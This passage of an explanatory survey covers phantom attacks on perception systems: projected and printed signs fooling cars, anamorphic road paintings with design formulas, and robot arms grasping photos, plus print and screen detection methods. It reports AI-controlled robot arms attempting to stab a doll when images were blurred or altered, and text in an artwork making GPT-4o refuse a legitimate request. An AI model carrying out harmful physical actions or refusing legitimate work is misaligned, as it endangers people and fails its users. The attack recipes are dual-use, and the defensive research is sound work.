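Nassi replied to such proposals that mitigating phantoms has a drawback, because a car that ignores everything its other sensors fail to confirm will probably have some accidents. The second fusion rule above has this problem, since it misses 11 pedestrians in 100. The team therefore looked for a way to recognise phantoms in the camera image itself.

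### GhostBusters

GhostBusters is a program that checks each road sign after the detector has found it. It cuts the sign and its surroundings out of the image and passes them to four small neural networks, each with a different input:

- The context network receives the surroundings with the sign blanked out. Its output indicates whether a sign would be expected there, for instance on a pole, or not, as in the middle of the road.
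- The surface network receives the sign itself in full colour. Bricks or leaves showing through the picture suggest a projection.
- The light network receives only brightness, calculated as the largest of the red, green and blue values of each pixel. A projected sign is usually brighter than a real one.
- The depth network receives the optical flow, a map of how far each part of the picture has moved between two frames. A real sign on a pole shifts against the background as the car moves, while a picture on a wall moves with the wall.

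A fifth network, the combiner, makes the decision. Its input joins the numbers from one inner layer of each of the four networks, which contain more detail than a verdict of "real" or "phantom". The combiner can therefore learn, for example, to give less weight to brightness when the surface looks convincing.

The researchers restricted what each network receives, which forced the system to learn four kinds of evidence. A single network given the whole image would have been simpler, but because phantoms in the training data are conspicuously bright, it could have done well by learning little besides brightness, then failed on a dimmer phantom. The face programs of 2017 failed similarly on prints from a new printer.

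The data came from a dashboard camera. The images of real signs were collected by driving around city streets at night, and those of phantoms by driving past projections on nine surfaces. The training set for the surface, light and depth networks had 20,432 images and the test set 5,108. The context network had its own set of 20,658 images, in which the bad examples were random pieces of road without a sign.

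GhostBusters had a true-positive rate of 0.994 at a false-positive rate of zero, where a positive is a phantom. In the terms used for face recognition, its APCER was 0.6% and its BPCER was 0%. The zero is less impressive than it looks because the researchers chose the threshold to produce it. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, zero errors would be compatible with a true error rate of about 0.06%, or one sign in 1,700. Some of the images showed phantoms, so the data allow an even higher rate, which matters because a car passes a great many signs in its lifetime.

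A single network trained on the same task had a true-positive rate of 0.976, also with no false positives. The committee therefore missed 6 phantoms in 1,000, compared with 24 for the single network. That is a real improvement, but most of the success on this test did not depend on the four-part design. The check takes little computation, since all the networks together have about a million parameters and took 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card.

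The researchers also tested each network alone, each group of three and all four together. The full committee did best, and with a few exceptions performance improved as the committee grew. At least two of the four networks disagreed on 90% of the images. If at least one network was wrong each time, their average error rate was at least 22.5% (a quarter of 90%). The combiner evidently corrects many of the individual networks' errors.

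In another experiment, the attacker had full knowledge of the networks. The researchers used eight standard methods to calculate small pixel changes that mislead a classifier, and the committee's accuracy held up much better than that of its individual members. These attacks would be harder to carry out with a real projector, because headlights wash out fine detail and the wall adds its own texture.

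The larger weakness is the narrow range of the test set. All the phantoms were projected road signs, and the real signs were filmed at night. The set had no pedestrians, and it had no screens or prints, so the rate of 0.994 does not apply to the sign in the McDonald's commercial. If the researchers divided the images at random, neighbouring frames of the same sign on the same wall ended up in both training and testing, which usually makes a result look better than it would on a new street.

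A printed sign would probably be the hardest case. Paper reflects headlights much as a real sign does, so its brightness need not be unusual, and a smooth poster has no bricks or leaves showing through. The context network could still detect a print that hung in an odd place, and the depth network could detect one that was part of a larger surface. Cutting out the printed sign and fixing it to a pole would remove those clues too.

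### A lottery number read as a speed limit

*bAdvertisement* tested a print, though without GhostBusters. The researchers, again from Ben-Gurion University, chose a lottery advertisement showing the winning numbers, which look a lot like speed limit signs. They changed one number from 35 to 30, because the Mobileye 630 PRO recognises signs for 30 km/h but not for 35. Then they printed the advertisement and attached it to the back of a car to imitate a bus advertisement. A Renault Captur fitted with the Mobileye device followed that car in a closed car park.

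The device reported a 30 km/h limit, as intended. In a second demonstration it reported a limit of 50 km/h, which it had read from another of the winning numbers. Nobody had altered that number, so any driver with this device who followed a bus carrying the original advertisement might have had the same false reading.

Two projector tests help to explain the result. The researchers drove towards a white screen at about 25 km/h, and the device accepted projected signs in colours that no real sign has. It also accepted signs projected onto the leaves of a tree. A lottery ball has the right shape, and shape seems to have been enough for the device to accept an image as a sign, at least in these tests.

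In the attack that *bAdvertisement* describes, somebody first breaks into a printing company's computers and changes the file before it goes to press. The paper did not demonstrate this step, and an attacker could get the same image onto the road more easily by putting up a poster. The paper also suggests that such an advertisement could slow traffic or make cars speed up. This would require a car that adjusts its own speed to the signs it reads, because the Mobileye 630 PRO only informs the driver, who can usually tell a bus from a road sign.

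The researchers' proposals include machine-readable codes on real signs and a shared database of sign locations. A car could then ignore a 30 km/h sign on a road where the database lists none. But the database would also lack temporary roadworks signs until somebody entered them, and the researchers point out that a false satellite-navigation signal could make the car look up the wrong place.

They also point out that a car may brake if it mistakes a person in a bus advertisement for a pedestrian, but it should brake for the bus anyway. The mistake causes trouble mainly when the picture calls for a different response from the surface it appears on, as with a speed limit shown on a bus or a pedestrian pictured on an empty stretch of asphalt.

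Tesla cars have also made accidental errors. One mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and slowed to a stop, and another mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Neither object was a picture of the thing the car reported, so these cases show loose matching of shape and colour more than a failure to recognise a flat image.

### Pictures that stand up from the road

Pavement artists paint stretched pictures that look like solid objects from one particular spot. *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) studies whether such a picture could make a car detect another vehicle on an empty road. All the tests were simulated.

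The calculation uses the same straight lines of light as the pinhole camera. Suppose the camera is at height $H$ and the imaginary object has height $h$ and width $w$ and stands at distance $d$. The line from the camera over the top of the object continues until it meets the road. The picture has to reach that point, so its length on the road is

$$L = \frac{d\,h}{H - h}$$

and its far edge must have the width

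$$w_{\text{far}} = \frac{w\,H}{H - h}$$

A flat picture on the road would have to be 20 metres long to look like a car-like object 1.8 metres wide and 1 metre high, 8 metres away from a camera mounted 1.4 metres above the road. Its far end would be 6.3 metres wide, which is wider than a traffic lane. The required length grows without limit as the object's height approaches the camera's. The picture cannot show all of an object taller than the camera, such as an adult pedestrian, because the line of sight over the object's top never reaches the road.

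An attacker can get around this by painting a miniature. To look like a car 0.7 metres high and 0.9 metres wide, the picture would have to be 8 metres long and widen to 1.8 metres, which fits in a lane. From the right spot, it would look as large as a full-size car 16 metres away, although its wheels would appear to touch the road only 8 metres away. Shuvo and Hossain say their patterns pass for ordinary road markings, but that is hard to believe of an eight-metre picture of a car, even a badly distorted one.

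Their program searched for the distance, width and height that best fooled the YOLOv2 detector. They then placed the resulting pictures on a road in CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested four other detectors. The success rate in the table is the average over distances from 3 to 9 metres. A frame counted as a success only if the detector was more than 80% confident in the wrong answer.

| Detector | Average success | Peak success begins at |
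|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 71% | 8 m |
| SSD | 54% | 7 m |
| YOLOv5 | 52% | 7 m |
| RetinaNet | 27% | 6 m |

The paper's headline figure of over 90% applies under the best conditions. The average was 56% in simulated rain and 63% at night. These patterns would have an advantage over projections because they also work by day.

The short range may be a bigger obstacle than the weather. A car covers the stretch from 8 metres to 3 metres in 0.37 seconds at 30 mph and in 0.22 seconds at 50 mph. The Tesla in the 2020 experiment needed about 0.42 seconds to recognise a stop sign every time. A tracker that needs about as long might ignore the painted car at 30 or 50 mph, though at 20 mph it would have 0.56 seconds. Shuvo and Hossain reason that such late detection leaves no time for safe manoeuvres and forces hard braking. However, they tested detectors, and a real car's tracker and planner might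 never act on such a detection.

They also simulated a network in which cars warn one another by radio. When one car braked for the painted obstacle and sent out emergency messages, other messages arrived later. With 120 vehicles, the peak age of the information a car had about its surroundings rose from 170 to 321 milliseconds. They assumed that the first car is fooled and sends the warning, so the result adds no evidence that a real car would be fooled.

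In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested phantoms on physical hardware, but with small robots. Their Yahboom X3 drives at 1 to 2 metres per second. A neural network takes the lower half of each camera image and outputs a point for the robot to steer towards. Five seconds into each run, a projector cast false lane lines onto the track. Over ten runs, the steering deviated from normal by an average of 0.27 on the controller's scale, compared with 0.72 when the researchers overwrote the steering command directly.

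The robot had one camera, no tracker and no other sensors, so it had none of the steps that might have rejected the projection. The projection added no processing time, because the network processed the misleading scene as it would any other. A program that monitors the computer for signs of an attack, such as slow responses, would detect nothing unusual.

### A wall painted to look like a road

Besides reacting to objects that are not there, as in these cases, a car can miss a real obstacle painted to look like empty road. In March 2025, the YouTuber and former NASA engineer Mark Rober built a foam wall across a road, with a picture of the road, sky and surroundings on it. A Tesla Model Y, which uses only cameras, drove through it at 40 mph, according to ZME Science. George (2025) reported in *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall* that a Lexus with lidar stopped in front of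 the wall.

The Lexus avoided a collision in all six tests, including the wall, according to The Car Guide's *Tesla’s Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober*. The Tesla also failed in artificial fog and heavy rain. Those two failures probably matter more for everyday driving, since drivers encounter fog and rain more often than painted walls.

Critics pointed out that Autopilot appeared to be off during parts of the test and that Rober had used more than one take. He had also tested Autopilot rather than Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced system. The Lexus came from Luminar, a lidar maker that later promoted the video. These are good reasons to doubt that the comparison was fair, but they don't establish whether a Tesla using FSD would have stopped.

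Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, tried this later the same month on a closed course, with FSD switched on for every run. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that a Model Y with the older HW3 computer and FSD version 12.5.4.2 did not detect the wall in any of several attempts, and Paul had to brake each time. A truck was holding the wall up, so a collision would have wrecked the car. According to Futurism, the wall appeared on the car's display only after Paul had crept forward until he was almost touching it.

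Paul then drove a Tesla Cybertruck with the newer HW4 computer and, according to CBT News, FSD version 13.2.8. The truck displayed the obstacle early and stopped by itself every time. Tesla had not added lidar or radar, so cameras can be enough to detect this kind of painted wall. Dnistran notes that HW4 cameras pick up more detail and that the newer software can process the video at full resolution.

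Either change could explain the improvement, but so could the light. Paul tested the Cybertruck in the evening, according to MotorBiscuit, and a picture of a daytime road matches its surroundings less well at dusk, when the sky has changed colour. The Model Y was also not running version 12.6, the latest software for its computer, although Dnistran doubts that this made much difference. Carscoops reports that Paul did not repeat the tests with a mannequin or in rain.

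The painted wall also changes which fusion rule is safer. A car that brakes only when camera and lidar agree would ignore a projected pedestrian but would drive into Rober's wall, because its camera would show open road. A car that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle would stop for the wall, but also for the projected pedestrian. The older Model Y had no second sensor, so neither rule would have helped.

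## Robot arms that reach for pictures

Many newer robot arms use a single network that turns camera images into movements, so unlike a car, they have no separate tracker or planner that could discard a false detection. In two tests from 2025, such arms reached for a photograph of laundry detergent on a screen and for a printed picture of a ball of paper.

A robot arm that reaches for a picture usually does little damage, but like a test of a whole car, the attempt shows whether a perception error leads to an action. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, proposes judging such machines by this as well as by classification accuracy.

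### From pixels to a grasp

Most VLAs have three parts, as Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*. A visual encoder turns each camera image into lists of numbers, one list for each small patch. A language model combines these lists with the instruction and, in some systems, with the angles of the robot's joints. An action decoder turns the result into movements, often dozens of small ones at a time.

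The encoder was usually trained earlier on captioned images from the internet, and developers change it little or not at all when they adapt the model to a robot. Like a recogniser trained on labelled photographs, it will probably produce similar numbers for a mug and for a good printed photo of one.

The robot training is mostly imitation. People steer the robot through a task many times, and training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded movements as probable as possible. For one recording, it minimises

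$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)$$

Here $a_t$ is the movement recorded at time $t$, $o_{\le t}$ stands for the images and joint readings up to that time, $l$ is the instruction, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the network assigns to that movement.

This formula doesn't require the target to have volume. Suppose one network reacts only to a mug's colours and outline, while another also measures depth to check that the front of the mug is 4 cm nearer than its outline. If every recording shows a real mug, both networks can imitate the movements equally well, so training doesn't favour the one that measures depth. It would if the recordings also included printed mugs that the person left alone, but people rarely record themselves leaving an object alone.

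The robot could also detect the difference by measuring how far its fingers close. They stop 8 cm apart around the mug but close almost completely on a sheet of paper. However, it can only make this measurement after the arm has reached for the picture.

### Laundry detergent on a screen

*PointVLA* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested several VLAs on a packing line. Two UR5e robot arms had to take laundry detergent from a moving conveyor belt and put it in a box. Each arm had a camera on its wrist, and another camera looked down from above. In a replay attack with a still picture, the researchers replaced the detergent with a screen on the belt that showed a photo of it. An onlooker at the side could easily tell the screen from real detergent, but the two looked very similar in the overhead camera's image.

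OpenVLA and DexVLA, which work from ordinary colour images, both tried to grasp the detergent in the photo, and DexVLA kept trying after it failed. PointVLA did not try to grasp it. PointVLA is DexVLA with an additional input, a point cloud, which is a set of measured positions in three-dimensional space. Comparing the two is therefore a fairly direct test of what the point cloud contributes.

The section describing the test gives no trial counts, so the result is hard to interpret. A policy (a program that chooses the robot's movements) that reached for the photo 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of not reaching for it in five trials in a row.

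The ordinary packing test gives another reason to want trial counts for the photo test. Its five steps were straightening the box, packing two items and closing two flaps. The results imply that PointVLA packed at least one real item in only 6 of 11 trials, compared with 7 of 11 for DexVLA. PointVLA did better overall because it got further with the later steps. Since it so often failed to pack real detergent, one or two trials in which it didn't pick up the photo would prove little. Li and colleagues presumably saw whether the arm stayed away from the photo or fumbled, but they do not define what counted as an attempt.

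### How the point cloud enters the network

PointVLA had far fewer recordings with depth measurements than with images alone, so it kept most of DexVLA unchanged and added a small branch for the point cloud instead of training a new network on both. The point cloud comes from a depth camera above the belt.

The branch first condenses the point cloud with a small convolutional network. The early layers of this network capture fine details and the later ones capture larger parts of the scene, and the branch combines the outputs of all of them. Li and colleagues had found that pre-trained encoders for three-dimensional data made the robot perform worse, often so much worse that it did not learn the task.

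The branch then converts the description to the format that DexVLA's action decoder uses internally and adds it to the numbers there:

$$h' = h + Wp$$

In this simplified form, $h$ is the decoder's internal state at one point, $p$ is the description of the point cloud, and $W$ is a matrix that training adjusts. The paper's diagram labels the last layer "zero linear", which normally means that $W$ starts at zero. If so, PointVLA behaves exactly like DexVLA when training begins, and training changes that behaviour only where the measured positions help PointVLA imitate the recordings.

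The decoder processes data through 32 blocks in sequence. To decide where to add the point cloud, the researchers had DexVLA fold shirts with individual blocks switched off. Switching off one of the first 11 blocks sharply reduced performance, and the gripper no longer closed tightly. Switching off a single later block made little difference, and DexVLA could do without up to five of these in a row. The researchers added the point cloud at five of the less important blocks to disturb the existing skills as little as possible. They chose the blocks using only shirt folding, so different blocks may work better for other tasks.

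Real detergent produces a raised patch in the point cloud, and every grasp in the recordings involved such a patch. The screen produced no raised patch of the right shape. Li and colleagues conclude that PointVLA recognised the space as empty. However, the point cloud of a screen on a belt also differed from everything in the training data, and a network can respond to unfamiliar input with useless movements or none at all. Glossy screens can also cause depth measurement errors. A trial with real detergent on top of the screen would help distinguish the two explanations, because a robot that recognises empty space should pick up the detergent.

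Another experiment in the paper makes the favourable explanation more likely. The robot learned to pick up a piece of bread lying on 3 mm of foam, and the researchers then replaced the foam with a 52 mm layer. The image-only policies pushed down towards the old height and failed. PointVLA raised its gripper and picked up the bread, so it must have used the measured height to guide its movements.

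The images did contain a hint of the new height. In the example camera's image, an 8 cm wide object spans 85 pixels at a distance of 60 cm and 93 pixels when raised 4.9 cm toward the camera. But a slightly larger object at the old height would look the same, and the image-only policies had never had to distinguish the two cases.

### A printed ball of paper

In *GP3*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with an actual print. Their two-armed robot had learned to pick up a crumpled ball of paper from a desk and throw it away. The robot had one camera facing forward and one on each wrist. The researchers replaced the ball with a flat printed picture of one. In the front camera's view, the picture looked identical to the real ball.

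The researchers compared their own policy, GP3, with two others. Diffusion Policy learns movements from images without treating depth specially. SPA uses an image encoder trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from several views. The table shows how each policy reacted to the print and how often it succeeded at ordinary tasks with real objects.

| Policy | Cameras | Reaction to the print | Real paper ball | All four ordinary tasks |
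|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 3 | Reached for it | 5 of 20 | 13 of 80 |
| SPA | 3 | Reached for it | 7 of 20 | 23 of 80 |
| GP3 | 1 | Reached for it | 14 of 20 | 51 of 80 |
| GP3 | 3 | Left it alone | 18 of 20 | 69 of 80 |

The appendix describes the test in more detail but gives no trial counts for the print either. As a check, the researchers put a real ball back, and GP3 with three cameras grasped it. The policy was therefore still working, but one successful grasp doesn't show how often it would reject real balls.

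Extra camera views evidently helped only a policy that used their geometry. GP3 needed the extra views, since it reached for the print when it had one camera. Diffusion Policy and SPA reached for it even with three cameras. DexVLA's failure fits this pattern, because the packing robot also had three.

GP3 uses the geometry because part of its training demands it. Its encoder starts from VGGT, a network that reconstructs a scene from several ordinary images. Qian and colleagues trained it further on 150,000 simulated images and 20,000 real ones, with the loss

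$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{camera}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{depth}}$$

The camera term penalises errors in the estimated camera parameters, such as position, and the depth term penalises errors in the estimated distance of each pixel. To reduce these errors, the encoder has to compare the views and use parallax, the difference in how much near and far points shift between them. A flat sheet and a ball therefore have different correct depths even if they look identical to the front camera. The researchers trained the policy to imitate movements only after this stage. The robot needs depth measurements during training but not in use.

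Diffusion Policy received the same three images, but it was trained only to imitate, so it could do well in training without comparing them. SPA's failure is more surprising, since its encoder had also learned about three-dimensional scenes. Qian and colleagues consider its features too coarse for precise work, and they might well fail to capture a difference of a few centimetres between a ball and a sheet. But SPA also picked up the real ball in only 7 of 20 trials, so it may have adapted poorly to this robot in general.

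Extra cameras can make a policy worse. In the ordinary tasks, Diffusion Policy succeeded 17 times out of 80 with one camera and 13 times with three, although this difference could be chance. In simulation, before the additional training, the success rate of GP3's encoder rose from 56% with one view to 66% with two, then fell to 62% with four. Each camera adds irrelevant detail as well as information about depth. With the additional training and a component that uses the instruction to direct attention across the views, the rates were 76% with one view, 82% with two and 84% with four.

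Nobody seems to have published a repeat of either test with a policy from 2026. The closest recent work is *See like a Robot* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways of giving depth measurements to π0.5, a newer VLA. Because PointVLA had no official code release, the researchers rebuilt its method on top of π0.5. They tested the policies on four tasks with real objects, such as stacking blocks and putting a peg in a hole, with 20 trials per task.

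Plain π0.5 succeeded in 37.5% of these trials and the PointVLA version in 46.3%. A new method, which gives the network the measured position of every pixel relative to the gripper, succeeded in 70.0%. The PointVLA version used a sample of 4,000 points per camera. Plain π0.5's low success rate shows that a newer image-only policy still has trouble with tasks that depend on exact positions, but it is not evidence that the policy would reach for a picture.

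A sample of 4,000 evenly spread points may be enough for a mug. At 60 cm, a mug takes up a square of 85 by 85 pixels, or 2.4% of the example camera's image, so about 94 of the points would fall on it. That should be plenty to reveal 4 cm of relief if the measurements are accurate.

### A prompt that excludes flat things

A simpler approach is to tell a vision-language model in words to ignore pictures. *DexGraspVLA* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this in a system for a robot hand with several fingers. The model acts as the planner and marks a box around the next object in the camera image. A separate controller then guides the arm and hand to that object.

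The planner uses one of its prompts to check whether the table is empty. Under this prompt, the model should count only objects with "noticeable height/thickness" and exclude flat items such as papers and mats, as well as light projections, shadows and surface patterns. As written, these exclusions cover both a printed mug and a projected one.

The planner uses this prompt only after a grasping attempt, and only if the user has given a general order such as "clear the table". The prompts for choosing the next object and marking its position do not mention flat objects. If a real bottle and a printed photo of a mug are on the table, the planner may correctly find that the table is not empty, because of the bottle, and then choose the photo as the next object to grasp. If the user asks for a specific object, such as "the mug", the planner never checks for flat objects.

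Zhong and colleagues did not test the instruction with pictures, so there is no direct evidence that it works. Their planner marked the right object in 149 of 150 cases, but all the objects were real. The experiments also used an older model, Qwen-VL-Chat, while the published prompts were written for the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. A more detailed prompt from Yang and colleagues helped GPT-5.5 with misleading photographs, but small models still made many errors when Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues told them to look for printed and on-screen faces. A simple, direct test would show the planner the same objects as prints and in reality, with and without the instruction, and count both kinds of error.

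### Trying the same grasp again

DexVLA repeats its attempts because the screen still shows the detergent after a failed grasp. The network receives nearly the same image as before and produces nearly the same movement. Many policies have no record of earlier attempts. The versions of π0.5 that Lee and colleagues tested, for example, receive only the current images and joint readings. They output 50 movements, carry out 25 and start again from a new image.

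The training data don't show a robot when to give up. Qian and colleagues recorded 100 successful demonstrations for each task, and Zhong and colleagues' dataset consists of 2,094 successful grasps. Such recordings contain no case in which somebody closes the gripper on nothing, looks again and leaves the object alone.

A planner that checks the result can get stuck in the same way. After each attempt, DexGraspVLA's planner checks whether the target is still on the table. A printed picture of a mug would still be there, so the planner would reset the arm and try again. The system's published description sets no limit on the number of attempts.

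Retrying a failed grasp makes sense when the object is real. DexGraspVLA succeeded in 90.8% of 1,287 tests with one attempt, 94.7% with up to two and 96.9% with up to three. It therefore failed three times on only 3.1% of real targets, but it would always fail on a picture, so three failures raise the odds that the target is a picture about 32-fold.

If one target in 1,000 is a picture, a target that the robot has failed to pick up three times still has only about a 3% chance of being one. It is far more likely to be a real object that is hard to hold. A limit of three attempts would end the loop whatever the cause of the failures, though the robot would abandon a few objects that it might have picked up on a fourth attempt. The limit would not prevent the first reach, which is the one that matters if a person's hand or something fragile is in the way.

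### When a false image hides a danger

A false image can also make a robot harm a real object. In November 2026, Robocurve, a company that tests robots, published an experiment called RoboSpoof (ASCII.jp, 2026). The researchers gave dangerous instructions to five AI models that controlled two robot arms using camera images. One of the five tasks was to stab the object on the table, which was a doll. The camera images showed the doll unaltered, blurred or replaced with an apple.

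Robocurve ran 300 trials with each kind of image across all five tasks. The models attempted the dangerous action in 81 trials (27%) with unaltered images, 263 (88%) with blurred images and 291 (97%) with images altered to look harmless. These figures include failed attempts.

The researchers edited the video digitally and used no prints, so to do this an attacker would need access to the images between the camera and the model. To get the same result with paper, someone would have to place a printed apple where it hid the doll from every camera without getting in the way of the blade. The experiment does not show whether this would work. *On the Vulnerability of LLM/VLM-Controlled Robotics* (2024) had already described a broadly similar digital test, which added a white rectangle to a robot's camera image to imitate an extra object.

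Blurring accounted for most of the effect, adding 182 attempts to the original 81. The convincing false images added only 28 more. The models apparently refused only when the image clearly showed what they were about to damage. It would be safer for them to refuse, or at least ask, when the target of a blade is unrecognisable.

The 27% for unaltered images depends heavily on the choice of models and tasks. In September 2026, Robocurve had tested three models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on five other hazardous set-ups or versions of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. Those images were unaltered, so the 97% in the headline is unrelated to the 97% in RoboSpoof. The three models attempted 248 of 300 tasks, or 83%. Editing the images could hardly have made much difference, since most of the models already attempted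 the tasks.

Written words can instead stop a robot arm from doing something harmless. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an artwork containing the phrase "stop look around" made an arm controlled by GPT-4o refuse a legitimate request. In RoboSpoof, a separate depth sensor might have detected a doll-shaped surface where the edited image showed an apple, unless the attacker had also altered the sensor's readings.

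## Recognising a print by its surface

None of the robot arms that reached for a picture had a step to check for pictures first. Such a step would need no extra sensor, because ink on paper and the pixels of a screen leave traces in the camera's image that a real object does not. Whether it works depends mainly on how much fine detail the camera records and whether the program was trained on a similar printer or screen.

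### What printing and re-photographing add

A printer has only a few inks, so it imitates intermediate shades with tiny dots that blend at a normal viewing distance. In this technique, called halftoning, dots cover a little of the paper for pale grey and most of it for dark grey. Each ink usually has its own grid of dots at its own angle, so a close-up of smooth-looking colour reveals a regular pattern.

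Ink on paper also has a limited range of brightness. If the white paper reflects 85% of the light and black ink reflects 4%, the brightest part of a print is about 21 times as bright as the darkest. The highlight on a glazed mug can be hundreds of times brighter than the mug's shaded inside, so a print has to compress that difference. This clue doesn't help when the object's own brightness range is small enough to print, as it may be for a matte mug in soft light.

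Paper has its own gloss. Some of the light that hits a surface reflects as from a mirror, while the rest enters the material and comes back out with its colour. Yu, Ng and Sun (2008), in *Recaptured photo detection using specularity distribution*, estimated the mirror-like share of the light at each pixel and examined how it changed across the image. In natural scenes, the changes roughly followed a Laplacian distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, so neighbouring pixels mostly had nearly the same gloss. In re-photographed pictures, the changes looked more like a Rayleigh distribution, in which small changes are common and no change is rare. The fine roughness of paper would have this effect.

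In *Is physics-based liveness detection truly possible with a single image?*, Bai, Ng and colleagues (2010) used the same mirror-like light to detect paper texture. Their classifier also worked, without retraining, on pictures re-photographed from LCD screens. Screens have no paper texture, so the classifier probably relied partly on something that prints and screens share.

A re-photographed picture has passed through two lenses, with a printer or screen in between, so its edges are softer. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (Sood, Natgunanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method that detected more than 99% of re-photographed images using only two measurements of edge sharpness. That test used only LCD screens under controlled conditions.

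A photograph of a screen shows stripes called moiré, because the camera captures one grid of pixels with another. If the screen's pixels are 0.27 mm apart and each camera pixel covers 0.25 mm of the screen, the two grids line up every 3.4 mm, so the stripes repeat every 13 or 14 camera pixels. According to Sood and colleagues, 4K and OLED displays weaken the stripes, and attackers can add noise to mask what remains.

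### A fake as a genuine image plus noise

Jourabloo, Liu and Liu (2018), in *Face De-Spoofing*, put all these traces into one model. If $\hat{x}$ is the list of pixel values in the genuine image and $x$ is the list for the fake, then

$$x = A\hat{x} + n = \hat{x} + N(\hat{x}), \qquad N(\hat{x}) = (A - I)\hat{x} + n$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves an image unchanged. The matrix $A$ covers changes that depend on the picture, such as the smaller colour range and the blur. The term $n$ covers what is added to the picture, such as reflections from the paper and moiré. $N(\hat{x})$ is the total difference between the fake and the genuine image.

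If a print keeps 80% of each pixel's brightness and reflects enough lamplight to add 30 levels everywhere, a pixel with a brightness of 200 drops by 10 to 190, while a pixel of 50 rises by 20 to 70. The noise therefore differs from picture to picture even if the printer, paper and lamp stay the same.

To find out what the noise looked like, the researchers photographed a careful print and a screen copy of a high-quality face image, then subtracted the original from each photograph. They used a Fourier transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine waves. The print produced a few sharp peaks among the fine waves, a sign that the same small pattern repeated across the picture. The screen's pixel grid produced similar peaks, and its moiré appeared among the coarser waves.

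They then trained a network to estimate the noise in any face image. For an ordinary fake nobody has the exact original, so they could not give the network the correct answer. Instead, they penalised it for finding noise in genuine faces, for missing noise in any part of a fake, and for finding no repeating pattern in a fake. A second network checked that the face left after subtracting the noise had the depth of a real face, and a third checked that it looked realistic. The depth check does not work for objects in general, because they have no standard shape.

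In the hardest OULU-NPU protocol, with new lighting, cameras, printers and screens, the method's average error was 5.6%, compared with 10.0% for GRADIANT, the best entry in the 2017 competition. When only the printers and screens were new, GRADIANT did better, with 2.5% against 4.3%, so modelling a medium's noise evidently did not solve the problem of unfamiliar media. Results were much worse when the method was trained on one collection and tested on another, with errors of 28.5% from CASIA-FASD to Replay-Attack and 41.1% the other way round. Jourabloo and colleagues suspect that the 41.1% came from training on Replay-Attack's coarse 320 by 240 pixel videos.

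Fine detail also mattered within OULU-NPU. Shrinking the input images from 256 to 64 pixels across raised the average error from 1.5% to 5.3%. The mug in the running example is 85 pixels wide, which is closer to the 64-pixel condition.

At 256 pixels, the penalty for finding no repeating pattern did not change the error. But training on close-ups of the cheek at the video's full resolution failed without that penalty. The smaller images probably retained almost none of the repeating pattern.

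### How close the camera has to be

At 60 cm, each pixel of the example camera covers a width of about 0.94 mm (60 cm / 640). If a print has 300 dots per inch, its dots are 0.085 mm apart, so about eleven fit across a pixel and about 120 fit in its whole area. The pixel records their average.

A camera needs at least two pixels for each repetition of a pattern to record it properly. For a pattern with spacing $p$, the greatest possible distance is therefore

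$$Z_{\max} = \frac{f\,p}{2}$$

For the dots this is 640 × 0.085 / 2, or about 27 mm. At that distance the image would cover a patch of paper only 2.7 cm wide, and many cameras could not focus that close.

Printers often group dots into larger halftone cells, which are easier to detect. The table is based on cells four dots wide and includes a typical computer monitor for comparison. The last column gives the image size needed to record the pattern from 60 cm with the same field of view.

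| Pattern | Spacing | Greatest distance, example camera | Image size needed at 60 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single printed dots | 0.085 mm | 2.7 cm | 151 megapixels |
| Halftone cells, four dots wide | 0.34 mm | 11 cm | 9 megapixels |
| Monitor pixels | 0.27 mm | 8.6 cm | 15 megapixels |

The example camera has 0.3 megapixels. A 12-megapixel phone camera with a sharp lens might just be able to record the halftone cells from 60 cm, but software can then discard that detail by shrinking the image. Sood and colleagues' detector, for instance, first shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels.

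When a pattern is beyond the limit, a pixel covering a width $w$ still keeps up to $p/(\pi w)$ of the pattern's contrast. At 60 cm, that is up to 3% for single dots, 12% for the cells and 9% for the monitor. The remaining contrast can appear as moiré, so a coarse print sometimes produces stripes too. Lens blur makes the stripes weaker still.

With enough magnification, a print's dots can help identify the printer that made it. Kim and Lee, in *Color Laser Printer Identification Using Photographed Halftone Images*, photographed pages from seven colour laser printers with an LG phone and a clip-on close-up lens. Their program separated the cyan, magenta and yellow dots and measured the angle, spacing and regularity of each grid. It identified the printer's brand in 94.4% of the test images and the individual printer in 76.0%. They kept the distance and camera angle fixed, which a robot could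 not easily do.

Two of the seven printers were the same model, and the program never mistook one for the other. Such individual patterns help a forensic examiner, but they make it harder for a program trained on one printer to recognise prints from another.

Some coarser traces remain visible from further away. For example, GhostBusters' surface network could detect bricks through a projected sign. A smooth print, however, has few such traces.

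### Pictures of objects in general

Gao, Ng and colleagues (2010) studied how to tell natural scenes from re-photographed ones, and named robot vision as a use. *A smart phone image database for single image recapture detection* (2011) mentions distinguishing the objects on a poster from real ones. In *Noise Modeling, Synthesis and Classification for Generic Object Anti-Spoofing*, Stehouwer, Jourabloo and colleagues (2020) wanted a program that could distinguish any real object from a picture of one. They describe their work as the first on this problem, despite these earlier studies. The newer element was their collection of everyday objects, filmed both directly and from screens.

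The GOSet collection has 2,849 videos of 24 objects, including a water bottle, a stapler and three shoes, on seven backgrounds. The researchers used seven cameras and list seven "spoof mediums", but six of these are screens and the other is the real object with no medium. Filming every combination of object, background, camera and medium would have taken 8,232 videos. GOSet contains no paper prints, so its results are about replay attacks.

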